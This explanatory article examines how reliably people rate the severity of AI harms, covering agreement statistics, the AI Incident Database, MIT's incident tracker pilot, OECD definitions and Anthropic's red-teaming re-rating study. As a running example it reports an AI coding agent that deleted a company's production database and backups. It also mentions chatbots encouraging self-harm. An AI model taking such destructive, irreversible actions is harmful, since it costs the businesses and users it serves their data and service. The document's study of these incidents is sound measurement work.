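# Reliability of human severity ratings used to label AI errors and harms

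## What a severity rating records and how agreement is measured

A severity rating is a person's judgement of how bad a harm or error is, usually on a short ordered scale such as minor, moderate and severe. Organisations that keep databases of AI incidents use these ratings to sort their reports. AI companies collect them from red-teamers, testers who try to provoke harmful answers from a model, and some developers turn them into numerical penalties that a model learns to avoid in training. Each of these uses rests on the assumption that another competent person would have given roughly the same rating. The usual check is to have two or more people rate the same items independently and calculate how much they agree.

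In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, and published accounts differ on how much harm this caused. *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the AI incident monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), lists a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, published on the blog of Railway, the company that hosted the database, says that Railway had recovered the database and that the customer had all its data again. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) likewise reported a restoration "apparently in full", after early messages from Railway had suggested that the data was gone. But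 Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes missing bookings, hours of disruption, reconstruction by hand, and months of data that nobody could fully recover. These accounts may differ only because they describe different moments in the same week.

Suppose two careful reviewers grade this incident on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). One has read Railway's post and gives it a 2, reasoning that it caused a very bad day or two but no permanent loss. The other has read Techzine and gives it a 4.

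### Severity, likelihood and harm that did not happen

Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens. The EU's AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines risk as the combination of severity and likelihood. An agent that wipes a company's only copy of its records does the same damage whether agents do this once in a hundred sessions or once in a million. A rater who lowers the deletion to "moderate" because it is rare has rated risk, and that rating is not comparable with one from a colleague who rated only severity.

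Raters also need to know whether they are grading what happened or what could have happened. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) calls actual harms "AI incidents" and potential dangers "AI hazards". It proposes classifying both by severity, with draft definitions of a serious incident, a disaster and a serious hazard. PocketOS counts as an incident because the outage happened. But if Railway had kept no off-site backups, the records would have been lost permanently, and a reviewer grading that possible outcome could defend a 5.

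Keeping likelihood out of a severity rating is harder for model outputs. A dangerous answer that a tester gets from a chatbot has usually harmed nobody, so the rater has to imagine a reader and guess what that reader would do, which is a judgment about likelihood. If the instructions don't specify the reader, each rater has to decide who it is.

A single severity rating also has to combine several aspects of harm. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists the type of harm (physical, psychological, economic and so on), its severity, its scope and its geographic scale as separate dimensions. A rater who can give only one number must decide privately whether a small loss to a thousand customers is worse than a ruinous loss to one.

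### Four sources of disagreement

Some disagreement is **random error**, or unsystematic variation. For example, a reviewer who rates a case 3 today might rate it 2 tomorrow. Tiredness adds to random error, and *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, cites evidence that long sessions without breaks make responses more variable. Random error is the least troublesome kind because it tends to cancel out when ratings are averaged. If the errors are independent, the average of four ratings has half the random error of a single rating.

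**Rater bias** is a rater's steady tendency to rate higher or lower than others. Having the same person rate more items does not remove it. If two raters have graded many of the same items, an analyst can estimate the average gap between them and subtract it, but this works well only if the gap is about the same size all along the scale, which it often isn't. In *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) list several habits that subtracting a constant cannot correct, including favouring the ends of the scale and favouring its midpoint. They also cite earlier research in which people's miscalibration was more complicated than a simple shift and stretch of the scale.

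**Missing information** produced the 2 and the 4 in the PocketOS example. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) names incomplete reports as one likely reason two reviewers differed when they graded AI incidents from written reports in a pilot study. The remedy is a better incident report. Adding raters doesn't help much, because ten people who read the same incomplete report may each guess differently about what is missing, or may all accept the same wrong account and agree perfectly.

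**Value disagreement** comes from different views of what is harmful. Two reviewers could read every document about PocketOS, use the scale in the same way, and still disagree about whether losing a day and a half of trading is a serious harm or an ordinary business mishap. Neither is mistaken, and the average of their grades may be one that nobody holds. James reports that many researchers now prefer to keep all the labels for subjective tasks instead of forcing one answer.

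Mishra and colleagues give a small model that makes some of this more exact. Let $V_i$ be the true severity of item $i$, which nobody can observe directly. Rater $j$ perceives it as

$$V_i^j = f_j(V_i),$$

where $f_j$ is that rater's own perception function. The rater then has to turn the perception into a score $S_{ij}$ on the scale, and the model describes this step with probabilities:

$$P(S_{ij} \ge k \mid V_i^j) = M_{jk}(V_i^j).$$

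$M_{jk}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives a rating of at least $k$ to a harm of a given perceived severity. It never falls as perceived severity rises, and using a probability allows for random error. Raters with different $f$ perceive the same harm as more or less severe, while raters with the same $f$ but different $M$ perceive it identically and rate it differently.

The model has no separate term for missing information. This matters less when raters can read the whole item, such as a chatbot answer, than when they know of an event only through press reports. The model also assumes that a worse item never looks milder to any rater. If one person thinks an insult is worse than a financial loss and another thinks the reverse, no single $V$ fits both. Mishra and colleagues suggest collecting separate scores for each dimension in such cases.

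If one rater grades an item 2 and another grades it 4, any of the four explanations could account for the difference. A study has to be planned to tell them apart, by having the same person regrade items after a few weeks, comparing raters' averages over many shared items, giving everyone the same complete file, and asking for reasons. Agreement statistics can't distinguish the explanations because they measure only how much raters disagree, not why.

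### The measures

**Percent agreement**, written $p_o$, is the share of items on which two raters chose the same level. It is easy to understand, but it overstates their reliability when most items belong at one level. Two raters who label nearly everything "minor" will agree on nearly every item, even if neither reads the reports.

**Kappa** corrects for this. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_c p_{1c}\,p_{2c}.$$

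Here $p_{1c}$ is the share of items that the first rater put at level $c$, and $p_{2c}$ is the same share for the second rater. $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each rater used the levels at these same rates but assigned them without regard to the item. The numerator is the observed agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means the raters agreed less often than expected by chance.

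Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to several raters, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the calculation. For each item, take the share of rater pairs that agree:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1),$$

where $n$ is the number of raters and $n_{ic}$ is how many of them put item $i$ at level $c$. If two raters say "moderate" and a third says "severe", one pair out of three agrees and $P_i$ is 1/3. The average of $P_i$ over all items takes the place of $p_o$. For chance agreement, square each level's share of all the ratings and add up the squares.

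Neither version takes any notice of order. A split between minor and moderate counts as heavily as a split between minor and severe, which is a poor fit for severity. **Quadratic weighted kappa** (QWK) penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance:

$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum_{a,b}(a-b)^2\,O_{ab}}{\sum_{a,b}(a-b)^2\,E_{ab}}.$$

$O_{ab}$ is the share of items that the first rater graded $a$ and the second graded $b$, and $E_{ab}$ is the share expected by chance, $p_{1a}p_{2b}$. So QWK is 1 minus the average squared gap between the raters, divided by the average squared gap that chance would produce. A gap of one level counts as 1 and a gap of three counts as 9. The formula treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, but an ordinal scale defines only the order of its levels. On many severity scales, the step from 4 to 5 is the difference between a serious injury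 and a death.

**Krippendorff's alpha** starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

with $D_o$ the average disagreement that occurred and $D_e$ the average to expect by chance. The analyst chooses how to measure distance between two ratings: 0 or 1 for unordered labels, or something like the squared difference for a scale. Alpha works for any number of raters and copes with gaps in the data, which makes it convenient when a large crowd has each rated a few items.

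The **intraclass correlation** (ICC) treats ratings as quantities and asks how much of their variance comes from real differences between items. For a single rating it has the form

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

James lists six variants of the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), and two choices among them matter most for severity ratings. The first is between absolute agreement and consistency. An absolute-agreement ICC keeps the rater term in the denominator, so a rater who always scores one level higher than the others lowers the result. A consistency ICC drops that term, so the offset has no effect. The second choice is whether the ICC describes the reliability of one rater's score or of the average of several raters' scores.

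### Ten incidents, two alarms

Two reviewers grade ten incidents from 1 to 3. Each gives one incident a 3 and the other nine a 1, but they pick different incidents for the 3. They agree on eight of the ten, so $p_o$ is 0.80. That seems high, but they disagree on both incidents that received a 3.

Each reviewer used "1" for 90% of the incidents and "3" for 10%. Chance agreement is therefore $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$, slightly more than they achieved, and

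$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx -0.11.$$

QWK is also about −0.11. The ratings differ by two levels on two of the ten incidents, so the average squared gap is $(4+4)/10 = 0.8$. The average expected by chance is $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 4 = 0.72$, and QWK is $1 - 0.8/0.72$.

The 80% is correct, but all of it comes from incidents that both reviewers considered trivial. They never agreed on an incident that at least one of them considered serious. A larger collection of the same kind would not fix this. If two reviewers each flag ten incidents out of a thousand, with no overlap, they agree on 98% of the incidents and kappa is −0.01. Anyone who collects severity ratings mainly to find rare, serious incidents should measure agreement on those incidents directly, because overall agreement can be high even when reviewers never agree on which incidents are serious.

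### The same order at different levels

Two reviewers can rank items identically without ever choosing the same severity level. If one rates four items 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the other rates them 2, 3, 4 and 5, percent agreement is zero and Cohen's kappa is about −0.23.

For QWK, the average squared gap is 1. The average squared gap expected by chance is 3.5, calculated over the sixteen pairs formed by matching each of the first reviewer's four grades with each of the second's. QWK is therefore $1 - 1/3.5$, or about 0.71.

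The table gives both examples under each measure and under two more, Bennett's S and Spearman's rank correlation, to show how much the choice of measure matters. Bennett's S, an early coefficient also in James's guide, corrects for chance as if every level were equally common. Spearman's rank correlation uses only the order of the ratings.

| Measure | Ten incidents, different alarms | Four items, one level apart |
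|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 80% | 0% |
| Bennett's S | 0.70 | −0.25 |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.11 | −0.23 |
| QWK | −0.11 | 0.71 |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distance) | −0.06 | 0.71 |
| ICC, single rating, absolute agreement | −0.13 | 0.77 |
| ICC, single rating, consistency | −0.11 | 1.00 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | −0.11 | 1.00 |

Whether the second pair of reviewers agree well enough depends on how their ratings are used. Either reviewer's ratings would work for deciding which item an investigator should open first. But if a rule sends every item rated 4 or above to a regulator, the first reviewer reports one item and the second reports two. A study that gives only a correlation shows how closely reviewers agree on the order of items, but not whether they assign the same levels.

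For two raters with unordered labels and no missing ratings, alpha is closely related to Cohen's kappa but not equivalent to it, as James describes it. Alpha calculates chance agreement from both raters' pooled grades and adjusts for small samples. On the ten incidents, these differences move the figure from −0.11 to −0.06, both with unordered labels and with squared distances.

### Thresholds and comparisons between studies

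Researchers often translate a coefficient into a word. MIT uses the most familiar set, from Landis and Koch (1977): below 0 is poor, up to 0.20 slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. These bands are conventions, and *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how surgeons classify shoulder fractures, calls them arbitrary while applying them. *Medical Diagnostic Tests*, a review of statistical methods, gives a stricter set in which 0.40 to 0.59 is weak and 0.60 to 0.79 only moderate, so a kappa of 0.55 can be "moderate" or "weak" depending on which reference a team cites. For the ICC, James reports that medical and psychometric researchers often want more than 0.75 before calling reliability strong. None of these cut-offs comes from an analysis of the consequences of a wrong severity rating.

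A higher coefficient in one study than in another doesn't by itself show that the first study's raters were more reliable. The table shows the problem with comparing different measures, but even values of the same measure depend heavily on which items the raters saw. Suppose each reviewer had instead given five of the ten incidents a 3 and five a 1, and that they still differed on two. Agreement would still be 80%, but chance agreement would be 0.50, and kappa would rise from −0.11 to 0.60.

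The spread of the items has a similar effect on QWK. Suppose two reviewers are always exactly one level apart. If the first uses levels 1 and 2 equally often, QWK is 0.33. It rises to 0.71 over levels 1 to 4, as above, and to 0.91 over levels 1 to 8 on a longer scale, even though the gap between the reviewers stays the same. A team that selects items ranging from harmless to very severe will therefore report better agreement than a team that studies only borderline cases, where grading is hardest and probably matters most.

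Averaging ratings also raises the ICC. If a single rating has an ICC of 0.40, the average of five such ratings has an ICC of about 0.77. Both figures correctly describe the same raters, so a reader who compares 0.77 from one study with a single-rater 0.40 from another would wrongly conclude that the first study's raters agreed more.

Small samples make all of this worse. If one reviewer in the ten-incident example moves their only alarm to the incident the other picked, kappa jumps from −0.11 to 1. *Dementia service readiness in Pakistan*, an assessment of health services, had 36 judgements bunched at a few levels and omitted kappa on the grounds that it would probably mislead more than inform. James recommends confidence intervals for the same reason, and also warns that high agreement only shows consistency, since raters can all apply a bad guideline the same way. Comparisons are most reliable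 between raters who graded the same items on the same scale under the same instructions, preferably with a full table of the ratings each one gave.

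## Incident reviewers: the AI Incident Database and the MIT AI Incident Tracker

The AI Incident Database is a public catalogue of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Its editors work from published accounts, mostly news stories but also lawsuits and company disclosures. Anyone can submit a report, and the Responsible AI Collaborative, which maintains the database, also looks for new cases. Editors group reports of the same event under one incident number. The database held more than 750 incidents and over 3,000 reports when Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) reviewed it in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*.

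Reviewers grade these incidents from press coverage. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, found that more than 99% of the reports were in English, and they expected the collection to lean towards newsworthy harms. Technical details are often missing because developers rarely publish them.

Hoffmann and Frase worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre whose staff classified several hundred of the incidents by hand. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, two CSET annotators classified each incident independently. Peers then reviewed the annotations, and a random selection got a further quality check before publication. This procedure can produce good agreement data, but CSET used two taxonomies, one after the other, and only the first had a field for severity.

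### The severity field that CSET dropped

CSET wrote its first taxonomy in 2021 and applied it to 100 incidents. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists its fields, including one called "overall severity of harm" with five levels:

- Negligible: a minor inconvenience or expense that is easy to remedy.
- Minor: limited damage to property, social stability, the political system or civil liberties.
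- Moderate: injuries but no deaths, or a material effect on finances, property, rights or social and political interests.
- Severe: a small number of people gravely injured or killed, or significant disruption across at least a region or a country.
- Critical: many people killed, or serious disruption on a national or global scale.

Annotators rated 46 incidents negligible, 19 minor, 12 moderate and 6 severe, and marked 16 as unclear. That accounts for 99 of the 100 incidents, so at most one can have been rated critical.

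The definition of each severity level from minor upwards also covers harm that nearly happened. A car that kills a pedestrian and a car that stops just short of one can both be "severe", so the scale merges actual and potential harm, which the OECD later separated into incidents and hazards. In a separate field, annotators marked 41 incidents as harm caused, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear. Only 16 incidents had an unclear severity, so at least 28 received a definite severity level even though it was unclear whether the harm had happened or nearly happened. Many of those 28 may be trivial cases where neither "harm caused" nor "near miss" fitted well.

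The ratings also appear inconsistent in at least one case. Annotators recorded deaths in eight incidents, and the written definitions place a death at severe or critical, but at most seven incidents can have had either rating. At least one fatal incident was therefore rated moderate or lower, or "unclear", even though death is about as clear a criterion as a severity scale can have. The annotators may have doubted that the AI system was responsible for the death, or someone may have made a mistake.

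CSET dropped the overall severity field from its second taxonomy, whose fields are listed on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page. The taxonomy does have a "tangible harm level", but this records whether material harm occurred, was imminent or might occur later. Annotators still counted deaths and injuries, but the instructions told them to count every injury regardless of how bad it was, so a lost limb and a scraped elbow each add one. Hoffmann and Frase left severity and the spread of harm to a future version of the framework, and said research into how to measure both was ongoing. Annotation stopped in June 2024 after nearly 300 incidents, according to the updated notes in CSET's repository for the taxonomy (CSET, 2023).

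The first taxonomy's page has the same description of the two-annotator procedure, but that description refers to the "second edition", so it is weak evidence of how CSET rated the first 100 incidents. The description clearly applies to the second edition, which had no severity ratings to compare.

### What the annotators disagreed about

Hoffmann and Frase describe where their annotators differed but give no statistics. The annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm, such as discrimination or harmful content, than about injuries and financial losses. They identified death most consistently.

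One of their examples is a Scottish football club that installed an AI-powered camera to follow the ball during matches. In October 2020 the camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, and viewers missed much of the game. Some people would call this a disappointment rather than a harm, while others would say that the fans or the referee suffered distress. Nobody disputes what happened, so a fuller report would not settle the question. This is a value disagreement about whether any harm occurred, which comes before the question of how severe it was.

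Paeth and colleagues, some of whom edit the database, reached a similar conclusion in 2024. They wrote that better definitions, examples and procedures had reduced the variation between CSET's annotators but had not removed it, partly because annotators differ in cultural and personal experience. They give no agreement statistic for severity, so their account doesn't show how large the remaining variation was.

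They also distinguish two kinds of missing fact. The company knows some facts but hasn't published them, so the editors can't get them. Other facts are unavailable to anyone. A system may never have logged what it did, someone may have destroyed the logs, or the number of people harmed may be impossible to establish. Better incident reports, the remedy described earlier, can't supply this second kind of fact, even if a law forces companies to report incidents.

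A reviewer also has to know what counts as one incident. Paeth and colleagues discuss the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against thousands of families. Many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. The scandal is very severe if it is treated as a single incident. If each family is treated as a separate incident, there are thousands of entries with widely varying severity levels, most of them lower than the level for the whole scandal.

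Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) ran into the same difficulty in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* when they used the database to estimate how often chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with people seeking support. They used a language model to search the entries and estimate how many cases each one described. The search found 12 matching entries for 2025. Six concerned individual people, three reported safety tests and three were composite stories covering many users. The 12 entries covered an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases. A reviewer rating the severity of a composite entry has to choose between rating the typical case and rating the total, which is uncertain by a factor of about eleven.

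A second taxonomy in the database, Goals, Methods, and Failures, records uncertainty more openly. Annotators quote the passage they relied on, give their reasons, and mark each classification as known or potential. The taxonomy covers the causes of failures and has no severity field, but the same method would work well for severity. A reviewer of the PocketOS deletion could record a 2 as known and a 4 as potential, and later readers would see that the gap came from doubt about whether the data had been recovered.

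### The MIT scale

The MIT AI Incident Tracker reintroduced severity ratings. It uses a language model to rate the reports in the AI Incident Database, which, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, cover about 1,600 incidents. People check the model, and the agreement among them is the main evidence here on how reliably anyone can grade AI incidents from press reports.

Each incident receives a separate rating for every type of harm, on a five-level scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). Mylius based the original ten types on CSET's work (*Scalable AI Incident Classification*, 2025). Five are material: injury or death, financial loss, and damage to property, infrastructure or the environment. The other five are breaches of privacy, differential treatment (discrimination), violations of rights, harm to democracy, and toxic or malicious content.

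MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* now has thirteen, having added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

Many of the levels have numerical criteria. The table shows the criteria for three of the ten types, in the version that MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the tracker, gave to a panel of experts who forecast AI harms.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment |
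|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or noticeable bias |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalised discrimination |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions |
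| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Systemic oppression at global scale |

Numerical criteria can remove a lot of disagreement. The two reviewers of the PocketOS deletion gave it a 2 and a 4 on a scale with no criteria. On MIT's scale for financial loss, a 4 would require a loss of at least $100 million, and no reading of the press reports supports a loss that large. The reviewers could still have a much smaller disagreement about whether the outage and repairs cost more than $10,000, which would make the incident a 2 rather than a 1.

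The drawback is that the severity levels are very wide, so one death and ninety-nine deaths get the same rating. The levels for financial loss mostly span a factor of a hundred, and a loss of $50 billion has no level, because level 4 ends at $10 billion and level 5 starts at $100 billion. Because the scale extends to human extinction, most incidents in a public database will fall into the bottom two or three levels.

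The severity levels for differential treatment have no numerical thresholds, so a reviewer has to decide whether a biased hiring tool shows "systemic" discrimination (a 2) or "institutionalized" discrimination (a 3). Two reviewers could easily agree about everything the tool did and still give different scores. Two of MIT's three new harm types, psychological and epistemic, will probably be at least as hard to grade.

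Mylius does not claim that a given level is equally severe across harm types. A 3 for privacy is worse than a 2 for privacy, but the scale does not establish that it is as bad as a 3 for physical harm, so an average of an incident's ten ratings would have no clear meaning.

### The June 2026 pilot

In June 2026 MIT published a pilot study in which two people with a background in AI research used this scale to rate ten incidents. The researchers chose one incident from each of the seven domains in MIT's catalogue of AI risks and a second from each of the three most common domains. The reviewers read the same reports and followed the same criteria and instructions as the language model, and were told to ignore anything else they knew about the incident. Each reviewer rated the severity of ten types of harm for every incident, which produced 100 pairs of ratings.

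QWK for those 100 pairs was 0.31, or "fair" by the Landis and Koch bands. The reviewers also assigned each incident a risk level under the EU's AI Act (minimal, limited, high or unacceptable), with a QWK of 0.56, or "moderate". They then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus label for every rating.

The gap between 0.31 and 0.56 is less informative than it appears. The AI Act's levels classify the system and its use, so a high-risk system can be involved in an incident that did almost no damage. The 0.56 also comes from only ten pairs of ratings. Suppose the first reviewer rates two incidents minimal, two limited, four high and two unacceptable. The second agrees on all but two, rating one high incident limited and one unacceptable incident minimal. QWK is then 0.54. If the second reviewer changes that last rating to unacceptable, QWK rises to 0.95. MIT warns that its measures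 with ten ratings are very uncertain for this reason.

MIT attaches that warning to the measures with ten ratings and not to harm severity, which has 100. But the 100 ratings come from the same ten incidents. If one reviewer misreads the reports of an incident, or takes a darker view of it than the other, several of its ten ratings are likely to shift together. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much information is left:

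$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of ratings, $m$ is the number per incident, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the disagreements within an incident. With $n = 100$ and $m = 10$, the ratings are equivalent to about 36 independent ratings if the correlation is 0.2, and about 18 if it is 0.5. The formula is exact only for averages, so it is only a rough guide for QWK. Resampling whole incidents would give a confidence interval that accounts for this correlation, but the interval would be wide with only ten incidents.

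### How many of the ratings were "negligible"?

Most incidents cause one or two types of harm, but the reviewers had to rate all ten. On MIT's current scale, "no reported harm of that type" counts as negligible, which is a rating of 1. According to MIT's *Harm Severity*, only one incident in the tracker has a rating above 1 for direct environmental damage. Most of the pilot's 100 ratings were therefore probably 1s.

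A QWK near 0.31 could describe quite different pairs of reviewers. Two reviewers might rate the same 87 of 100 items a 1, and each rate eight items a 3, with only three of those in common. They would agree exactly on 90% of the items and disagree mainly about which harms are serious, yet their QWK would be 0.32. If two reviewers instead use all five levels equally often, a QWK of 0.31 means an average squared gap of about 2.8. Their ratings typically lie more than a level and a half apart, so they agree on very little. A table of how often each combination of ratings occurred, broken down by harm type, would show which case is closer to the truth.

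Combining ten harm types into one coefficient can also make agreement look better than it is. Suppose both reviewers always rate environmental damage 1, and each tosses a coin to rate toxic content 2 or 4. Their ratings of toxic content agree only by chance. If an analyst pools equal numbers of the two types, however, QWK is 0.67, because both reviewers rate toxic content higher than environmental damage. The pilot's 0.31 is also a pooled figure, so agreement within a single harm type could be lower. It could also be higher for some types, particularly those with deaths or financial losses to count.

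The pilot can't show why the reviewers differed. Besides incomplete reports, MIT suggests the reviewers' different levels of experience and categories that call for judgment as possible causes. Giving both reviewers the same file was sensible because neither had more information than the other, but they could still fill the gaps with different guesses. Neither reviewer graded the incidents twice, so there is no estimate of random error. With only two reviewers, a steady bias in one also can't be distinguished from an opposite bias in the other.

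### Comparing a model with a consensus

MIT used the 0.31 figure as a baseline for language models. Several models met or exceeded it on harm severity, which MIT took as a sign that automated classification can approach the reliability of expert review. However, the figures are not directly comparable, because the baseline compares one reviewer with another, while each model's score compares the model with the consensus label.

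A consensus label is usually an easier target. One reviewer's ratings contain all of that reviewer's random error, and discussion or averaging removes some of it. For a rough estimate, treat QWK as a correlation $r$ and the consensus as the average of the two reviewers' ratings. A third person who is exactly as reliable as the first two would then be expected to correlate with the consensus at

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+r)/2}} = \frac{0.31}{\sqrt{0.655}} \approx 0.38.$$

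If the discussion arrived at the true severity every time, rather than at an average of the two ratings, the figure would be $\sqrt{0.31}$, or about 0.56. In either case, a third reviewer with no more skill than the original two would probably "exceed the human baseline". A fair test would compare the model with each reviewer separately, or compare the model and a third reviewer with the same consensus.

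The consensus labels can also be wrong, because two people who discuss their disagreements will end up with one answer whether or not it is right, and that answer may be the more confident person's. MIT accepts that more reviewers per incident would make the labels more reliable, and plans a larger study.

MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* page now states that the automated ratings agree with an expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. This is reassuring only if the two experts agree well, because a model that matched a QWK of 0.31 could still be a poor guide to an incident's severity.

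### The earlier spot-check

In April 2025 Mylius, who built the first version of the tool, reported an informal check of its ratings. In about 20% of incidents, the tool's severity rating may have differed by one or two points from that of a person who read the reports. A few incidents showed much wider gaps, some of which he traced to thin or inconsistent reports. Differences were more common for types of harm that depend on wording than for those with quantities.

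The 20% figure is compatible with a QWK of 0.31, although it sounds much better. The pair of reviewers above who agreed on 90% of items had a QWK of 0.32. Two people differed enough in the pilot that a second person might have agreed with the tool on some of the incidents counted in the 20%, so that figure should not be called an error rate.

Severity ratings can still be useful for tracking trends when agreement on single incidents is low. MIT reports, for example, that the severity of toxic and malicious content rose over seven years, with fewer negligible ratings each year. A rater who always rated half a level too high would not change this trend, and random error would largely average out over hundreds of incidents. But the same trend could appear without any change in the incidents themselves if journalists changed which stories they covered or wrote about them more alarmingly.

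### When severity becomes a threshold

Official definitions of AI incidents usually set thresholds for reviewers to apply, rather than a rating scale from 1 to 5. The OECD's 2024 definitions set two thresholds among actual harms. An AI incident is any event in which an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. It becomes a serious incident if someone dies or suffers serious harm to health, if the disruption of critical infrastructure is serious and irreversible, or if the breach of rights or the harm to property, communities or the environment is serious. A serious incident is a disaster if it also disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope.

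Apart from death, nearly every criterion for a serious incident contains the word "serious". The OECD calls the assessment "highly context-dependent" and expects each jurisdiction to define seriousness in its own way. It also allows a series of smaller incidents to add up to a serious one, so deciding what counts as one incident has legal consequences here. Two regulators can apply the same definition to the same facts and reach different answers without either misreading it.

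The OECD's threshold for a serious incident also doesn't match a boundary between two levels of the MIT scale. A death puts an incident at level 3 for physical harm, and every death is serious under the OECD definition. But MIT's level 2 runs from moderate to severe injuries, and the OECD counts serious harm to health as serious, so a level 2 incident may or may not be serious under the OECD definition. For financial loss, which the OECD includes under harm to property, there is no dollar figure to compare. PocketOS could be a serious incident or an ordinary one, depending on what "serious harm to property" means for a small software company.

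If the rule is to report everything at level 3 or above, a disagreement between 1 and 2 has no effect on reporting, but one between 2 and 3 determines whether the incident is reported. In the hypothetical pair with 90% agreement, thirteen items got a 3 from at least one reviewer and only three got it from both. Either reviewer working alone would send a regulator eight reports, and the other would have sent only three of those eight.

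*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how well people agree on a yes-or-no judgment of this sort. It classified 1,331 incidents involving children, mostly from the OECD's monitor, with 47 from the AI Incident Database. Coders flagged a plausible worst case where reports could not confirm whether a harm had fully materialised. Two coders rated a random sample of 150 incidents before any discussion, and their Cohen's kappa for the flag was 0.58. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the kind of failure behind it.

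Because the flag is not a severity rating, comparing its 0.58 with MIT's 0.31 can't show that a yes-or-no question is easier. The sample is much stronger than MIT's, though, with 150 separate incidents instead of ten. Jiao and colleagues treat the flags as indicative only. Their coders seem to have agreed more on the kind of harm a child had suffered than on whether to flag a worst case, although differences in how common each answer was could explain part of the gap.

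Legislators have mostly dealt with the difficulty by setting a very high threshold. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's SB 53 and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act apply to a handful of frontier AI developers and cover only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control over a system. The EU's AI Act applies to more companies, but in their view its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that are serious by common-sense standards. A high threshold probably does reduce disagreement between reviewers, since few people would dispute that a hundred deaths are severe. It does so by excluding cases in the middle of the scale, which make up much of the AI Incident Database.

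## Red-teamers: how harmful was the model's answer?

Red-teamers attack a model so that its developer learns about harmful answers before the public does. They can read the whole answer they are grading, so they don't face the gaps in press coverage that troubled the incident reviewers, but they usually have to imagine the harm the answer would cause.

Red-teamers often judge whether their own attempts to get a harmful answer worked. They know what they were looking for, so they may see it in a vague answer that anyone else would find useless. They may also want an attempt to count after spending several minutes on it. A more ambitious tester may instead dismiss an answer that would alarm a stranger. Because each tester grades only their own conversations, high self-ratings could reflect either skill at breaking models or generous scoring, and there is no way to tell which from the ratings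 alone.

### Anthropic's re-rating experiment

In an early measurement of this problem, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) collected 38,961 attempts by 324 US crowdworkers to make an AI assistant say something bad, reported in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. After each conversation, the worker rated their own success from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

This rating measures success, not severity, so a worker who set out to get a mild insult, and got one, could fairly give a 4. Ganguli and colleagues also asked how harmful and how actionable the answers were, but saw no clear signal in those ratings and didn't report them. CSET also had a severity field and dropped it.

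They then took 1,000 of the transcripts and had three other people rate each one on the same scale. Fleiss's kappa among the four raters, including the worker who had made the attempt, was 0.32. When the researchers reduced the scale to two classes, counting 3 and 4 as success and everything else as failure, kappa rose to 0.49. Leaving out the original worker raised agreement on both versions of the scale, to 0.55 for the two-class version. Ganguli and colleagues describe these results as "poor to fair agreement".

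The step from 0.49 to 0.55 understates how far the workers differed from the reviewers. Four raters form six pairs, and only three include the worker. If the three reviewer pairs average 0.55 and all six average 0.49, the pairs with the worker average about 0.43, assuming chance agreement is similar throughout.

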